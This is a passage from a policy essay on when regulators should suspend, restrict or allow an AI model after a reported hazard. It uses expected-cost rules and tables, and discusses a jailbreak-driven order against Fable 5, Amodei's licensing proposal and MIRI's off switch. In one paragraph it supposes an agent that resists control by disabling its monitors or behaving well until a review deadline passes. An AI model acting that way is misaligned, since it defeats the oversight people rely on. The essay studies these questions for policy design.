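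If suspension prevents all the loss, its total cost is just *S*. The expected cost of restriction is *C* plus the loss that gets through, which is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. The official should therefore suspend when

*p*(1 − *r*)*H* > *S* − *C*.

Suppose suspension costs $20 million a day and restriction costs $4 million, so the right-hand side is $16 million. These figures and the ones below are invented.

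| Daily loss if the hazard is real (*H*) | Share a restriction prevents (*r*) | Suspend if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $200 million | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $20,000 million | 0.8 | 0.004 |

If a good restriction is available and the possible loss is moderate, the official should suspend only if the hazard is more than 40% likely to be real. With a poor restriction, the threshold falls to 10%. If the possible loss is a hundred times larger, the official should suspend once the probability passes 0.4%, or one in 250, even if a good restriction is available.

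The official can also do nothing, at an expected cost of *pH*. When *H* is $200 million and *r* is 0.8, restriction beats doing nothing once *p* is above 2.5%, and it remains the best choice up to 40%. That range probably covers a lot of real reports. But when *r* is 0.2, restriction is never the best choice. The official should do nothing if *p* is below 10% and suspend if it is above. A graduated default therefore makes sense only if the intermediate measures are good enough. Without them, an official who goes straight from doing nothing to suspension may be acting rationally.

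The official will rarely know *r*. Suppose a new filter is equally likely to prevent 80% of the loss or none of it. Then *r* is 0.4 on average, and the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 0.4 to about 0.13. Testing the filter for an afternoon could be more useful than debating how likely the hazard is.

Suspension may not prevent all the loss either. Suppose it prevents only 90%, because some attackers have already saved what they need from the model. Then 0.9 − *r* replaces 1 − *r* in the rule, and the threshold in the first row doubles to 0.8. If restriction and suspension prevent the same share of the loss, the official should never suspend, however large the loss.

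The rule doesn't account for changes over time, although a jailbreak becomes more dangerous as it spreads and a suspension becomes more expensive as customers leave. It adds everyone's losses together, so a small inconvenience for a million programmers can outweigh a serious injury to one patient. It also leaves out what officials would learn from each measure. Finally, it averages a catastrophe over many decisions like any other loss, even though a society may not survive to make the later decisions.

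It also leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms. At the threshold of 0.004, 249 out of every 250 suspensions would be needless. The regulator could justify each one on the numbers, but companies and judges would see that it was almost always wrong, and they might stop cooperating before the one real case arrived. By publishing its reasoning, including the low probability, the regulator could defend a few such suspensions, but probably not hundreds.

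People can also abuse the rule by claiming an enormous *H*. If somebody says a flaw could cause losses of $20 trillion a day, the threshold falls to four in a million, and nobody can distinguish that risk from zero for a new AI model. A frightening claim would then be enough to justify suspending any model. Officials could prevent this by requiring minimum evidence, such as an outsider reproducing the fault, before they give much weight to the largest losses. Reproducing the fault takes time, but a suspension that lasts only until someone has tried is much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

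### Amodei's blocking power

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Fable 5. He argued that laws requiring companies to be transparent, which Anthropic had supported until then, were no longer enough. He wanted the US to regulate advanced models roughly the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the model's risks were unacceptable.

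Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) is more cautious than this may suggest. It would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It lists options instead of settling on one design. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation or, "in extreme cases", restrict a model already in use.

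Several optional rules would limit that power. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, and not on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and it might need to sue instead of imposing a measure directly. With all these rules in place, officials could hardly have issued the Fable 5 order, which rested on their own view of a single company's model.

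These safeguards prevent arbitrary orders, but they also prevent some justified ones and could make the agency slow. Suppose an evaluator approves a model in May and somebody finds a serious flaw in June. If the agency can't use its own judgment, it may have to wait for the evaluator to review the model again. The framework has an exception for imminent catastrophic risks, which could allow temporary measures or a faster lawsuit, but someone still has to decide whether the risk qualifies.

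Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The exemption for small companies somewhat weakens the first accusation, but a large competitor might still find the rules easier to bear if it had already built a testing department. Just Security reports that Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

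Forecast International argues that Amodei's essay might weaken any challenge Anthropic brought to the order, because the government had acted on one of his four risks and had relied on a third party, Amazon. But Amazon would not qualify as an independent evaluator under Anthropic's framework, because it has a large financial interest in the company. The argument is stronger if the third party was the National Security Agency, which officials reportedly said had verified the jailbreak, since Amodei allows a government agency to do the testing. Even then, nobody published the finding or gave Anthropic a quick way to contest it, and Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions as well as for the power itself.

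### MIRI and the off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, proposes much broader measures. Its researchers believe that companies will soon build systems better than the best humans at any task, without knowing how to control them, and that the likely result is human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore recommends that countries first build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects) and then probably use it to halt development of the most advanced AI for a long time. Development of narrow systems, such as those for medical research, could continue.

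In MIRI's account, an AI disaster that people recognised as a warning might lead to a short pause in one or more countries, which would give them time to negotiate a lasting one. MIRI adds that governments might not want to wait for such a warning, because a catastrophe could come without one. The short pause resembles a suspension, but it would cover many companies and prepare for a longer stop instead of a return to service.

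*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what an off switch would need. All the plans it compares depend on controlling the specialised chips that run AI. It rates each possible measure by how ready the technology is. Governments could track shipments of new chips or inspect data centres without solving any technical problem, but chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use don't yet exist even as working prototypes. In 2024, the think tank CNAS proposed similar chips that would stop working without a valid licence, according to Axios.

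The three researchers conclude that governments must build this infrastructure before they need it, because chips become harder to track as they spread. They called their ideas "relatively nascent" when they announced *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They also treat restricting training and restricting the use of finished models as separate abilities, so an off switch could have intermediate settings. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that building an off switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

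The main objection is that this would take too much surveillance and central control. The catalogue of possible measures includes spying on AI projects and tracking where leading researchers are and whom they work for. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous systems after release would be even more intrusive. MIRI also accepts that concentrating control could help an authoritarian government entrench itself, but it considers this risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together.

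MIRI thinks it "seems uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. The principle may be uncontroversial, but the Fable 5 order showed how quickly people disagree once a particular government holds that power. Gruetzemacher raises the more practical objection that preparing society to withstand an AI incident is politically easier than pausing AI.

Amodei differs from MIRI mostly over timing and who should lead. He compares today's models to cars, aircraft and drugs, though he says they may soon resemble nuclear materials and need harsher measures. He also wants democracies to keep their lead in AI, whereas MIRI regards racing to build superintelligence as one of the main dangers. In terms of the rule above, MIRI's researchers believe that *p* is high, that *H* is the loss of everything, and that no restriction short of a halt would prevent much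 of that loss. Anyone who accepts those three estimates should support a halt, so most of the argument is about whether to accept them.

### A short stop, a review and a graded return

One compromise is to stop the system automatically for a short, fixed time, have someone independent review the evidence, and then bring the system back in stages. This approach allows for the possibility that officials may have to act before they know how serious an incident is, and it is meant to keep a quick decision from leading to a long shutdown. Two proposals come close to this. Anthropic's option for temporary measures would have them lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them, and Gruetzemacher's circuit breaker for accidental failures would restart the system in "safe mode".

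The value of such a stop depends heavily on the review. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being real, a real hazard would cost $2,000 million a day, and a repair will take ten days. As before, suspension costs $20 million a day, and restriction costs $4 million and prevents 80% of the loss. The system is off during a two-day review and, if the review finds a real hazard, stays off until the repair is complete.

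| Response | Expected cost if the review catches every real hazard | Expected cost if it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend for all ten days | $200 million | $200 million |
| Restrict for all ten days | $240 million | $240 million |
| Stop for two days, then return in full if cleared | $48 million | $444 million |
| Stop for two days, then return with the restriction if cleared | $78 million | $155 million |

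A two-day stop followed by a full return is by far the cheapest of the four responses if the review is perfect, but the worst if the review misses half the real hazards. Bringing the system back with a restriction costs $30 million more if the review is perfect, but it limits the damage if the review is poor, and it is cheaper than a ten-day suspension in both columns. The graded return is therefore useful mainly as insurance against a bad review. The figures assume that reviewers never mistake a harmless fault for a real hazard. Such mistakes would make both kinds of short stop more expensive.

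Two days may also be too short, because few governments could find evaluators and arrange their access that quickly. A judge would be even less likely to reach a sound conclusion in that time. Whoever designs the process then has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the stop lapses, a dangerous system may return because the reviewers were slow, but if it continues, the company is back in an open-ended suspension.

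Whether an unresolved stop should lapse could depend on what caused it. Anthropic's option favours returning the system to service, which suits an outsider's disputed claim about a jailbreak. A fixed deadline would be dangerous for a system that is actively resisting control, because it would only have to behave well until the deadline passed. So the stop might lapse after a disputed report but continue after an agent has tried to disable its monitors. Officials would then have to classify the incident early, when they know least about it.

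Companies might also report fewer near-misses if a report could trigger an automatic shutdown of their product. Exempting faults that companies find and report themselves would help, though the exemption could not cover a fault that was still causing harm.

Automatic shutdowns can also be abused, because anyone who knows the trigger can try to set it off. If a published jailbreak were enough to take a model offline for two days, a competitor or a hostile government could disable it repeatedly by saving up several jailbreaks and publishing them one at a time. Each shutdown would be short, but customers would soon leave a service they couldn't rely on. Automatic shutdowns are therefore much safer for single sessions, agents and test runs, where a false alarm does little harm. Before a public model goes offline for everyone, a named person should have to decide that the evidence justifies it,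 even if that person has only an hour.
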